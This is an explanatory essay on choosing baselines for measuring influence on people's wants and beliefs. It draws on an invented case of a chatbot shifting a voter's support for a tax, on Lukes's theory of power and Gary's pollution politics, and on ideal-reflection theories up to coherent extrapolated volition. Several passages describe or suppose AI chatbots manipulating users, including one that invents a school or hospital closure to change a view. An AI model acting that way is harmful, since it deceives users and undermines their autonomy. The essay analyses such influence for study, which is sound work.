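# The baseline problem in measuring influence over what people want and believe

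## What a measure of influence compares

Friends, teachers, newspapers, advertisers and software all change what people want and believe, and researchers in several fields try to measure by how much. Political scientists estimate a campaign's effect on voters, economists model how one party's choice of information changes another party's opinion, and computer scientists test how far a chatbot can shift a user's views. None of them can tell from a person's present opinions alone how much any one source contributed. They have to compare those opinions with a baseline, which represents what the person would otherwise have wanted or believed. Several baselines are available, and they give different figures. The baseline problem is the difficulty of choosing among them.

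Influence here is the difference between a person's actual wants or beliefs and those at the chosen baseline. The term does not imply blame, since a good geography teacher has a great deal of influence.

### Compared with what?

The sentence "the chatbot influenced her" leaves out what the chatbot is being compared with. The statistician Paul Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) states that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". If t is the treatment and c is the alternative, Y(t) is a person's outcome under t, Y(c) is the same person's outcome under c, and the effect of t is Y(t) minus Y(c). For someone who got t, a statement about what would have happened under c is a counterfactual. Choosing a different c can change the effect, even though the person has done and thought exactly the same things.

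Some philosophers include the alternative in the causal claim itself. Jonathan Schaffer defends a form with four places, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*: C rather than D causes E rather than F. Schaffer (2011) argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that courts already reason with contrasts. To decide whether a defendant's breach of duty caused the damage, a court replaces the breach with lawful conduct by the defendant, rather than simply deleting it. On that account, a court would compare a speeding driver with the same driver at the legal speed, not with an empty road.

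Holland also named the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. If a child spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme, for example, nobody can observe the score that child would have got that year on the usual one. Holland described two ways around this. Researchers can assume that the thing under study would have stayed the same, as scientists do with stable laboratory equipment, and use an earlier measurement in place of the missing outcome. Or they can give t to some people and c to others and compare the averages, which yields an average effect for the group but not the effect on any one member. Both methods rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

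### Four baselines for one person

An invented example shows how much the measured influence depends on the choice of baseline. Ana lives in a town that will soon vote on a local tax. On a scale from 0 to 100, her support for the tax is 40. She discusses it with a chatbot on and off for a month, after which her support is 60. Because the case is invented, every baseline can have an exact value.

The *starting-point baseline* is what the person wanted or believed just before the influence began. For Ana that is 40, so the measured influence is +20. Some definitions include this comparison. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something they were "not initially inclined to do". Anyone who uses this baseline to measure the chatbot's effect is using the first of Holland's solutions and assuming that nothing else would have moved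 Ana that month.

The *natural-drift baseline* is what the person would have come to want or believe over the same period if ordinary life had gone on without the influence. Local newspaper stories about potholes and conversations among neighbours would have been enough to take Ana to 50. Measured from there, the influence is +10.

The *no-interaction baseline* is what the person would want or believe if they had not dealt with this influencer, allowing for whatever would have taken its place. Suppose that without the chatbot, Ana would have taken her questions to a campaign website instead, one that also favours the tax, and ended the month at 58. Against this baseline, the chatbot's influence is +2.

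The last, the *idealized-reflection baseline*, is what the person would want or believe after thinking well, with full information and free of distortion. It resembles the "real interests" in Steven Lukes's theory of power. Ana would have been at 70 after ideal reflection, so the influence is -10.

| Baseline | Ana's support at the baseline | Influence (60 minus the baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | +20 |
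| Natural drift | 50 | +10 |
| No interaction | 58 | +2 |
| Idealized reflection | 70 | -10 |

A critic of the chatbot could publish the 20 and its manufacturer could publish the 2, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. The -10 means that Ana finished 10 points short of her reflective view after using the chatbot, not that the chatbot lowered her support. With the rival source she would have finished 12 points short, so on that comparison the chatbot left her slightly nearer to her reflective view.

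The figures also differ in how a researcher could learn them. A survey gives the 40 and the 60. A researcher needs Holland's averages to estimate the 50 and the 58. These come from people like Ana who spend the month without the chatbot or with the rival source, and they describe the group, not Ana. No survey can give the 70, because no group of people has thought ideally about the tax.

### What fills the gap

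The 50 and the 58 are easy to confuse because the chatbot is absent from both. In the drift figure, the rest of Ana's month goes on and nothing replaces the chatbot. In the no-interaction figure, something else replaces it, as usually happens in practice.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered to pay a randomly chosen 27 percent for staying off their platform for six weeks, and the rest for staying off for only the first week. According to app records, most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram went to other apps on the phone. Only about nine minutes a day of the Facebook time went offline, according to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram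 can boost emotional well-being*. The people who left Facebook reported a slightly better mood, by 0.060 of a standard deviation. Allcott and colleagues think this mostly reflects the difference between using Facebook and using other apps, which in Schaffer's form is the effect of Facebook rather than whatever else was on the phone.

What replaces the thing removed varies from study to study. When Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones, they spent a substantial part of the freed time on activities that were not digital. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. In 7.7 percent of the written answers from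 the fourteen-day group, participants described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. That group's loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group. If the researchers had blocked only ChatGPT, many participants might have switched to another assistant, and the study would have measured the effect of losing ChatGPT rather than of losing AI assistants altogether.

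"Without the influencer" is also ambiguous because it can mean that one person loses the influencer or that everyone does. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young American TikTok users how much money they would need to give up a second app. The participants answered for a world in which TikTok stayed, one in which only they had left it, and one in which a national ban had removed everybody. Snapchat, mainly a messaging app, gained almost no value on balance when only the user left TikTok. Under a ban, the share of people who valued it more exceeded the share who valued it less by 14.8 percentage points. More than 800 University of Chicago students also limited their TikTok and Instagram use as a group. They replaced 86 percent of the time they gave up with extra time on other social apps, compared with 9 to 41 percent in some earlier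 experiments on individuals. The student exercise had no randomized control group (people who do not receive the treatment and so supply its baseline), and the contrast is only suggestive.

A person who quits a technology while others keep using it is also still affected by it. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose best friends have picked up harmful habits of social comparison from heavy use. Alice can avoid social media entirely and still live with what it did to her friends. In the same way, if half of Ana's town consults the chatbot, its arguments will reach her through her neighbors, and the 50 will reflect those arguments.

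One response is to make the designer name the alternative. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on how far an AI system may move a person's preferences. They measure the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, and those expected under a reference policy, then cap the total distance over time. The reference might be minimal intervention or, for a tutoring system, a human tutor. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where existing preferences already carry harm, as with addiction or discrimination.

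### Influence and wrongdoing

Once someone has picked a row, Ana's table shows whether there was influence and how much, but it doesn't show whether the influence was bad. If the chatbot showed Ana the town's real accounts, the +20 may be fine. If it made up a plan to close the school, the +2 came from a lie, and the lie would be wrong even if the influence were zero. Judging the influence requires asking whether the change was legitimate, meaning that it came about in an acceptable way, whatever its direction or size.

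Philosophers who write on manipulation make a similar separation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from when and why manipulation is wrong. In one of its cases, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into holding firm may do right on balance, although an honest method would have been better. Some influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and whichever comes first will sway the patient. This does not justify every deliberate attempt to sway someone, just as the unavoidable bumping in a packed subway car does not excuse shoving a rival out of the door.

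AI researchers have a practical reason to separate influence from wrongful influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most real-world systems that interact with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. If all influence were wrong, nearly every such system would be at fault. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) scores how effectively a model changes minds separately from how manipulatively it behaves.

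Judging an influence to be wrong takes a premise beyond the measurement. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations shifted moral judgments for fourteen days, and called the development alarming. The fourteen days measure only how long the shift lasted. The alarm draws on another finding, that participants found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one about equally convincing and so seem not to have noticed the attempt to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, makes the premise explicit in its coding rules, which count a shift in someone's values as distortion only if the person does not endorse it or it conflicts with their authentic values. Whoever applies that rule has to decide which values are authentic, which is close to deciding what the person would think on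 reflection.

### The dilemma

A baseline from actual life already includes influence. Parents, newspapers and earlier software helped put Ana at 40, and they still affect the 50 and the 58. An idealized baseline avoids this but requires a judgment about what good thinking is, and people disagree about that.

The contamination is a practical problem for researchers as well as a philosophical one. A central difficulty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) is that the data come from users whom earlier recommendations have already biased, so researchers cannot directly recover what a user would have liked under a different system from the start. Looking for unexposed people does not help much either. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), social media is now so common that it is essentially impossible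 to find a sample of non-users who represent the general population.

### Why wants are harder than beliefs

Beliefs can often be checked against outside evidence. Suppose Ana thinks the tax would cost her household 300 a year and the town's budget puts it at 120. If the chatbot moves her from 300 to 120, an observer can say that it moved her towards the truth without working out where drift or a rival source would have left her. There is no comparable figure for checking her support for the tax. Kanwal and Tran respect this limit in their own proposal, which requires that an AI system not increase, on average, the errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. The rule covers only factual error, not moral disagreement.

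Many researchers also hold that people partly construct their wants while answering questions about them. Kanwal and Tran collect the evidence. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the probabilities are identical. They express different preferences when asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and their answers also shift with the wording and order of survey questions. On this view, Ana may have had no exact number in her head for the first survey to measure. Her 40 depends partly on how she was asked, and a different wording could have changed both that starting figure and the +20.

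How much this matters depends on the want. Kanwal and Tran place passing urges in one layer and abstract values such as security and benevolence in another, which changes slowly. They also cite findings that choosing changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Ana had barely considered the local tax before the survey, so her view on it is probably one that answering could change.

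## Lukes on power: real interests and the silence over pollution in Gary

People who never complain about their situation may be content with it, or they may be quiet because somebody who gains from their silence helped to shape what they want. Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, built a theory of power around this second possibility in a short 1974 book, *Power: A Radical View*. Applying the theory requires saying what people would have wanted without that influence. The second edition (Lukes 2005) reprinted the text almost unaltered and added two chapters answering critics, and the third (2021) added two more with empirical cases.

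### Power without a complaint

American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s looked for power in open disputes. Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and counted whose proposals won. Different people won on different matters, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that a group can also win by keeping a matter from coming up for decision, and they told researchers to look for grievances that never got a hearing. Lukes calls Dahl's approach the one-dimensional view of power and Bachrach and Baratz's the two-dimensional view. Both approaches detect power only where somebody objects. Where a researcher finds no grievance, Bachrach and Baratz presume that people agree with how things are.

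Lukes's own three-dimensional view drops that presumption. He argues that the most effective use of power stops grievances from forming. It shapes what people perceive and want until they accept their place, perhaps because they can imagine no alternative or think the arrangement natural. Ordinary influences such as the mass media and upbringing can do this. Nobody has to intend the result, and a company can exercise this power by doing nothing.

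Under the definition Lukes gave in 1974, A exercises power over B if A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Any such claim implies a counterfactual, that B would otherwise have done, thought or wanted something else. If A and B openly disagreed and A won, an observer can assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. If B never objected, the observer has to find other grounds for the counterfactual and must also explain how A prevented the objection.

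A may affect B by talking B out of a mistake, so Lukes counts the effect as power only if it goes against B's real interests. He defines these as what B would choose under relative autonomy, especially independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation. He insists that B, not A, must identify these interests, because a ruler who could declare what other people's real interests are could use that to justify tyranny. He also cites a test from the political theorist William Connolly: one policy is more in your interest than another if, having experienced the results of both, you would choose the first for yourself. Nobody can live under both policies at once, so Connolly's test faces Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference.

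### Gary and East Chicago

Lukes took his main evidence from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which asked why many American cities took so long to make dirty air a political issue. In Lukes's account of the study, Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

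Crenson traced the delay to U.S. Steel, which had built Gary and brought it prosperity. For a long time nobody raised the issue of pollution, because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists did raise it, the company frustrated them for years by refusing to take a side. One activist remembered executives who agreed that air pollution was terrible but did nothing either way, and he wished there had been a fight. The company also influenced the content of the rule that Gary finally passed, again without taking any action.

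East Chicago stands in for what Gary would have done without that dominance, so the measured effect is the thirteen years between the two dates. This is Holland's comparison of groups with one city in each group and no random assignment. Any other difference between the cities could therefore account for part of the gap. Crenson reported that Gary also had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had none when it passed its rule. Party machines trade in specific favours, and clean air yields few of them, so Crenson expected strong parties to hold the issue back as well. Gary's politicians may account for some of the thirteen years.

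East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had one, U.S. Steel. In Schaffer's terms, comparing the two cities shows the effect of having one dominant employer rather than several, not the effect of having U.S. Steel rather than no steel company.

Crenson then compared interview data from political leaders in 51 cities and found that the pollution issue did worse where industry had a reputation for power. Lukes notes that the correlations are rather low, with most between 0.20 and 0.40 and the highest at 0.61, and he calls Crenson's hypotheses highly plausible but only weakly supported. He also cites Newton (1972), who suggested that some forms of American city government may be bad at handling air pollution, whoever holds power. Similarly, Szymanski's *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (2025) compares two heavily industrialized states between 1954 and 1970 and looks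 to the institutions they inherited to explain why New Jersey moved ahead of Ohio.

A more basic limit of the evidence from Gary is that the dates show what two city governments did, not what residents wanted. Lukes's claim that people would rather not be poisoned, even if they never say so, is hard to dispute. But he makes it on the condition that cleaner air would not mean losing their jobs, and people in the region had reason to doubt that. In the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018), Carl Weigand, a pollution-control official in the same industrial area, describes how in 1969 a company could keep the rules from being enforced just by calling a councilman and mentioning that it could move its operation. A steelworker who heard such hints might keep quiet about the smoke while wanting clean air as much as anyone.

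On that reading, U.S. Steel's power suppressed a demand but did not change the want behind it. Lukes partly grants this, since he places Crenson's study on the borderline between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional views. In 2005 he also described the steelworkers' real interest more fully, as having both clean air and jobs. Having both would have required pollution controls across the United States, so that no town lost out by adopting them. The example of East Chicago in 1949 is not evidence of what people would have chosen under nationwide controls.

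### When control weakens

A comparison over time avoids the problem of mismatched cities. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, writing in a Fascist prison, argued that a subordinate group may profess a borrowed view of the world in normal times and reveal its own only occasionally, when it acts independently. Lukes therefore proposes watching what people do in "abnormal times", when control over them weakens. Gramsci's example was the French Revolution, which violently interrupted the Church's contact with the faithful and caused it incalculable losses. Lukes adds the example of how Czechs reacted when the Communist authorities relaxed their control in 1968.

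Lukes also looks for evidence in normal times, in what people do when they see a chance to escape a low position. He tests this on India's caste system, which outsiders have often taken for a genuine consensus in favour of hierarchy. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes frequently took up the vegetarianism, teetotalism and rituals of the Brahmins and rose to a higher position in a generation or two, although the system's principles forbade it. A sceptic can answer that people who try to rise within a hierarchy have accepted it. Lukes thinks the ban on rising weakens that answer, but he turns to less ambiguous cases. In a village that the political scientist A. H. Somjee studied, respect for age and the cohesion of caste groups declined over five successive council elections after universal suffrage arrived. Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the hierarchy, converted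 in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. The most notable recent conversion was to Buddhism under B. R. Ambedkar in 1956.

These cases show that apparent consent can give way quickly. They are weaker evidence of what people would have wanted without influence, because new influences arrived as the old ones weakened. Elections brought candidates, and Ambedkar was a leader with his own message. A convert's beliefs changed through both the loss of one set of teachers and the gain of another. Lukes himself says that evidence of this kind can never be conclusive.

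Alternatively, the wants may have been there all along. The political scientist James Scott (1990) argued that slaves, serfs and untouchables usually see through their domination and put on a show of deference for their masters. If he is right, abnormal times reveal wants that people had prudently hidden, and power had a large effect on what they said but little or none on what they wanted. Lukes replies that disguise and real acceptance can coexist, even in the same person. He also points out that Scott drew his evidence mostly from openly coercive societies, where acceptance is less likely.

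One of Lukes's examples, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, is less open to Scott's reading. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, although women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. Sen saw in this a quiet acceptance of deprivation. The women's physical condition gives a baseline for their beliefs that does not depend on what they told anyone. But it does not show who or what produced the gap between their condition and their answers. It is also harder than Sen's phrase suggests to exclude a Scott-like explanation, that widows thought complaining was pointless or unwise.

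### Which influences to remove

If a researcher could remove U.S. Steel's power over one Gary resident and then ask her what she wanted, her union, church, newspaper or family might still have shaped her answer. Ted Benton (1981), whose objections Lukes quotes at length, asked how anyone could know that enough of A's power had gone, and how to exclude pressure from some third party C. If the researcher removes C as well, and then the next influence, the imagined person has less and less of a life. Alan Bradshaw, who published the first criticism of the book in 1976, complained that the exercise leads towards "a ridiculously barren, asocial arena". Benton added that someone with a radically different upbringing might not be the same person, in which case her preferences would be little evidence of the interests of the woman in Gary.

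He also doubted that B has the last word on B's real interests. B's choice takes place under conditions that may never have existed, so an observer has to decide which conditions count as autonomous and then work out what B would choose in them. Benton called the resulting problem for political movements the paradox of emancipation. If a movement wants to free people whose present wants are a product of domination, respecting those wants leaves the domination in place, but overriding them means that the people did not achieve the result themselves.

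R. A. Young (1978) attacked the link between autonomy and interests. He saw no reason to believe that people free of power would act in their own interests, and he accused Lukes of implying that only power makes people act against them. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981) replies that Young misread the theory. A smoker may freely light a cigarette while preferring, on her own considered view, to give up. Lukes can accept that she is acting autonomously against her interests, so long as those interests have a basis in some preference she would hold autonomously. This is a good defence against Young, but it leaves interests resting on hypothetical desires, and an observer still has to say what the smoker's considered view would be. *Social Theory and the Problem of Power Part 5* (2013), on the website Social Theory Applied, lists this reliance on hypothetical desires among the main criticisms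 of Lukes.

Colin Hay (1997) found Lukes's approach condescending, since it sets an enlightened academic above people who supposedly cannot see their own interests. He also held that Lukes runs together the analysis of who affects whom and the critique of whether the effect is legitimate. Hay wanted people who disagree about legitimacy to be able to share one account of who has power. In Gary, they could agree that the company's reputation delayed the rule for some number of years while disagreeing about whether the delay wronged anybody. Under Lukes's 1974 definition, they could not agree that the company had exercised power until they had settled what was in the residents' interests. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that every conception of power carries a moral and political viewpoint, including those that their supporters present as purely analytical. That may be true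 of the word "power", which people use to pick out the effects they think important, but it is a less persuasive reason for not reporting the delay separately from whether it was wrong.

### What Lukes gave up

*Must Radicals be Marxists?* reports an early concession by Lukes, who admitted in his reply to Bradshaw that his notion of power was "in a sense Marxist" because it involved real interests. He made larger changes in 2005, when he called his old definition entirely unsatisfactory in several respects. He had treated power as something that exists only when someone exercises it, whereas power is a capacity that may never need to be used. He had also assumed that power over others always harms them, and so overlooked teachers, parents and orchestra conductors. His definition had described domination, the kind of power in which the powerful restrict other people's ability to live as "their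 own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he borrows from Spinoza.

Measuring influence from a baseline captures only the effects someone has had. A newspaper owner might be able to turn a town against a tax but never print a word about it. By this measure, the owner has no influence on the vote, despite having the capacity to influence it. To detect that capacity, a researcher needs a different counterfactual, namely what would happen if the owner tried.

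Lukes also stopped treating B's interests as a single thing. A person's interests can be their preferences, whether or not they have had a chance to express them. They can be the conditions anybody needs for a decent life by their own standards, among which Lukes lists health, shelter and an unpolluted environment. Or they can lie in living a worthwhile life, whatever that turns out to include. The second sense makes the Gary case easier, because clean air is then in the residents' interests whatever they would have chosen, and nobody has to work out what they would choose under relative autonomy. It helps much less with the choice between clean air and a job, because Lukes also says that a person's interests can conflict.

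In his answer to Benton, Lukes now says that what counts as a real interest depends on the researcher's explanatory purpose, framework and methods, which the researcher must justify, and that there is no canonical set of real interests. A materialist will look at material interests, while a rational choice theorist will ask what people would choose from a wider set of options. This concedes more than it first appears to, because two researchers could agree on every fact about a silent town and still disagree about whether anyone dominated it.

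Lukes still defends the outside standpoint. He reinterprets "false consciousness", the old Marxist phrase that Hay and others held against him, as the effect of a power to mislead, which covers everything from censorship to presenting a changeable arrangement as natural. He argues that an observer can recognize this power without claiming privileged access to the truth. He also thinks there can be evidence of relative autonomy. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose members quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. Lukes finds this compelling provided that one can show that no "third source" was putting pressure on the women. This makes Benton's objection something fieldworkers can check, although the women's groups seem to be a third source themselves, since they changed their members' minds.

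### Power, luck or structure

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who works with rational choice theory, offers a different account of how a company can get its way without acting. He argues that some groups are systematically lucky, meaning that the structure of society gives them what they want. He warns against assuming that someone else must be holding down a powerless group, since people often fail to organize for reasons internal to their own group. Crenson's study includes such an explanation. The costs of pollution control fall on a few firms, which resist, while the benefits are spread so thinly over everyone else that few people bother to fight for them. Residents could therefore stay silent for years even if no one had shaped what they wanted.

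Lukes and Haglund answer that the powerful often help to create the obstacles that Dowding treats as given. The powerful can make organizing harder, as American employers do when they dismiss union supporters and face only mild penalties. They can also affect whether people recognize their interests at all. Lukes and Haglund's example comes from Thomas Frank's book about Kansas, where politicians often presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, although farm property made up only a tiny share of the assets taxed. Tax records can show that voters were wrong about who paid the tax, without any theory of real interests, but they can't show how many voters would have opposed repeal had they known. In Gary, Lukes and Haglund show that a powerful company could have made it harder for residents to organize, but they give no way to tell how much of the thirteen years was due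 to the company and how much to the difficulty of organizing.

Clarissa Hayward accepts more of Lukes's project than Dowding does but objects to its focus on agents. In their dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?*, she and Lukes discuss housing markets in older American cities, which favour the wealthy and the racially privileged. Lukes speaks of power only where identifiable people or organizations could have made a difference, so that others can hold them responsible. Hayward replies that constraints produced by many people, none of whom controls the result, can still be unequal and open to remedy. Their disagreement affects what a researcher should remove when constructing a baseline. Lukes would change the conduct of U.S. Steel and leave the rest of Gary as it was. Hayward would also consider changing the arrangement under which a whole city depended on one employer. The comparison with East Chicago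 is much closer to Hayward's version, since the cities differ in their number of employers, not in how a particular company behaved.

*Lukes on power*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, argues that Lukes's book says very little about the social arrangements that enable some groups to sway others, and that he comes closer to analysing the word "power" than to explaining power. This criticism is fair to the 1974 essay, which requires researchers to name a mechanism but relies on Crenson for its only detailed example. By 2005 Lukes had several more examples, including John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian education trained girls to see submission as part of their nature. Mill's example concerns wants much more directly than Gary does, but it lacks a comparison case like East Chicago because there was no comparable population of women who had not received that education.

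### Two baselines in one definition

Lukes's phrase "relative autonomy" covers two different baselines. Choosing "independently of A's power" removes one influencer, which gives a no-interaction baseline. But when he discusses Gary, he also supposes that residents have a real choice and fuller information, which moves towards an idealized baseline. Benton's question about C has force because removing A's power does not by itself provide that choice or information. Without U.S. Steel's power over them, the residents may still know very little about what the smoke does to their lungs.

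Lukes's 1974 definition of power requires both baselines. Ana ended her month with the chatbot at 60, against 58 with the campaign website and 70 after ideal reflection. If the 70 can stand for her real interests, the chatbot moved her slightly towards them, and Lukes would have called that influence and not power. Had it left her at 50, it would have moved her eight points away from them, and he would have called it power. In that case, a researcher would need the 58 to work out how much of her shortfall came from the chatbot, and the 70 to say that the chatbot's effect was bad for her.

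Even the no-interaction baseline does not work for Lukes in one kind of case, which he identified himself. If two influences act together and either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing. If the website alone could have brought Ana to 60, the chatbot's measured influence would be zero, and so would the website's. Lukes wants to say that both exercised power, in what he calls the operative sense, though neither changed the result. He then sets aside the problem of identifying such cases.

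Researchers can improve on Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago by studying more cities, matching them better on party organization and employers, and following them for longer. They still would not know what Gary's residents would have chosen with better information and without fear for their jobs. Crenson could rely on an ordinary opinion about the value of human life in the case of poisoned air, and few readers will object. When reasonable people disagree about what to want, somebody has to specify how much the person choosing knows and which influences she has escaped. Philosophers' accounts of ideal reflection try to do this.

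## Ideal reflection as the yardstick: from full-information theories to coherent extrapolated volition

Lukes judged influence by what people would choose under relative autonomy, but he left open how much they would know and how well they would reason. Moral philosophers have tried to spell this out while asking what is good for a person. On a full-information theory, something is good for Ana if she would want it after learning all the relevant facts and thinking clearly about them. This also supplies a yardstick for influence, which harms a person to the extent that it moves her desires away from what she would want after ideal reflection and benefits her to the extent that it moves them closer.

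### A measure with a sign

The other baselines also give figures with a plus or a minus, but the sign only records a direction on the scale. Ana's +2 against the no-interaction baseline means that the chatbot left her slightly keener on the tax than the campaign website would have. It does not show whether that was an improvement. To find out, a researcher has to measure the distance to her reflective view twice. Let a be her actual view, b the view she would have held without the influencer, and m her view after ideal reflection. The harm is then

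|a − m| − |b − m|

With a at 60, b at 58 and m at 70, this is 10 minus 12, or −2. A negative result means the influence helped the person. If the chatbot had left Ana at 50, the result would have been +8, or eight points of harm.

A campaign that took Ana from 58 to 82 would score zero, because 58 is 12 points below the ideal and 82 is 12 points above it. The formula also doesn't account for the methods used. A chatbot that moved her from 58 to 70 by inventing a hospital closure would score −12, the best score available. Anyone who objects to the lie needs a separate test of legitimacy.

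### From Brandt's therapy to Yudkowsky's extrapolation

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, gave an early version of the full-information theory, which David Sobel quotes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Sidgwick tied a person's good to what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. Later writers shared roughly this aim but disagreed about how to reach it.

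Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, vividly and at the moments when it can affect a desire. A smoker might picture damaged lungs whenever she felt a craving. Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning, in which an association fades once experience stops supporting it. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure. He tried to keep other people's influence out of the procedure by excluding a speaker's prestige, loaded language, rewards and punishments.

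That precaution covers only the therapy, not the person's life before it. If a sect instils a dread of outsiders in someone so early and so deeply that no facts can loosen it, the dread survives the therapy and counts as part of her reflective view. The formula then implies that the sect brought her to her ideal.

Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) distinguishes the actual person, with her present ignorance, from a version of her who is "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. On his account, what is good for the actual person is what the informed one would want her to want. Railton does not use the informed person's desires for herself, because the two have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up the session times. Her informed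 counterpart already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but would still tell her to check.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser can reasonably want Ana to have only those desires that she could rationally acquire, and that these depend on what the adviser could reliably explain to her. If Shemmer is right, the 70 has to be a view that Ana could come to hold for reasons she understands.

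The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was looking for a goal that people could safely give to an extremely powerful AI system. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is B. To extrapolate a volition is to start from the actual person and work out what he would want after certain changes. Yudkowsky names four:

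- Fred knows more, and so asks for box B.
- He thinks faster, and so notices in advance the simpler plan that he would otherwise have found after another week.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he acts from hatred, he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
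- He has grown up further in the company of other people, since Yudkowsky does not want the views of somebody who made every decision alone in a padded cell.

Brandt and Yudkowsky disagree about what counts as a distortion. Brandt removed the pressure of other people so that only the facts would influence a person, while Yudkowsky includes social life because he thinks it helps make people nicer. A person's reflective view of how much she owes her parents, for example, might well differ between the two procedures.

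A population's extrapolated volitions are coherent where many of them strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Yudkowsky discounts a volition for *spread*, when it is unpredictable, and for *muddle*, when it contradicts itself, so the strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. He also wants an AI system to need more agreement to steer people into a specific future than to prevent one. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the system should stop rather than guess. He soon doubted whether such rules belonged in the first version, since they might make it too hard for people to replace that version with a better one.

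### What one adviser can know

An adviser with a perfect forecast would have to know what it is like to experience each option. Velleman (*Brandt's Definition of Good*, 1988), Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel criticized full-information theories on this point. As Sobel later summed it up, they could not see how anyone could have such a forecast for every option in a life. His example is a first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, but once she has had one, she can no longer experience any of the others as someone who has never kissed anybody.

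The word "vividly" also causes trouble. Even an adviser who takes in every fact has to describe each one somehow, for example as a survival rate or a death rate. Brandt's ban on loaded language does not help when neither description is loaded.

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises two further problems, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that the adviser may stop caring about the same things as the person. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack empathy. Her adviser needs empathy to know how much her criticism hurts them, and so will want her to stop. But she may be as unmoved by this advice as someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. Benton made a similar objection to Lukes when he doubted that a woman with a radically different upbringing would still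 be the same person.

Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined obtuseness, the adviser must fully appreciate both, but appreciating each requires being a different sort of person. A mind flexible enough to become either might have no settled character from which to prefer one. Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments work against advisers who know everything, but not against those who know only as much as the person herself could take in.

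In the master's thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what already motivates her. If the woman without empathy wishes she were kinder, the adviser's wish for her to hold back is no longer foreign to her. This reply saves the theory for people who have the right ideals, but not for someone who is content to be blunt.

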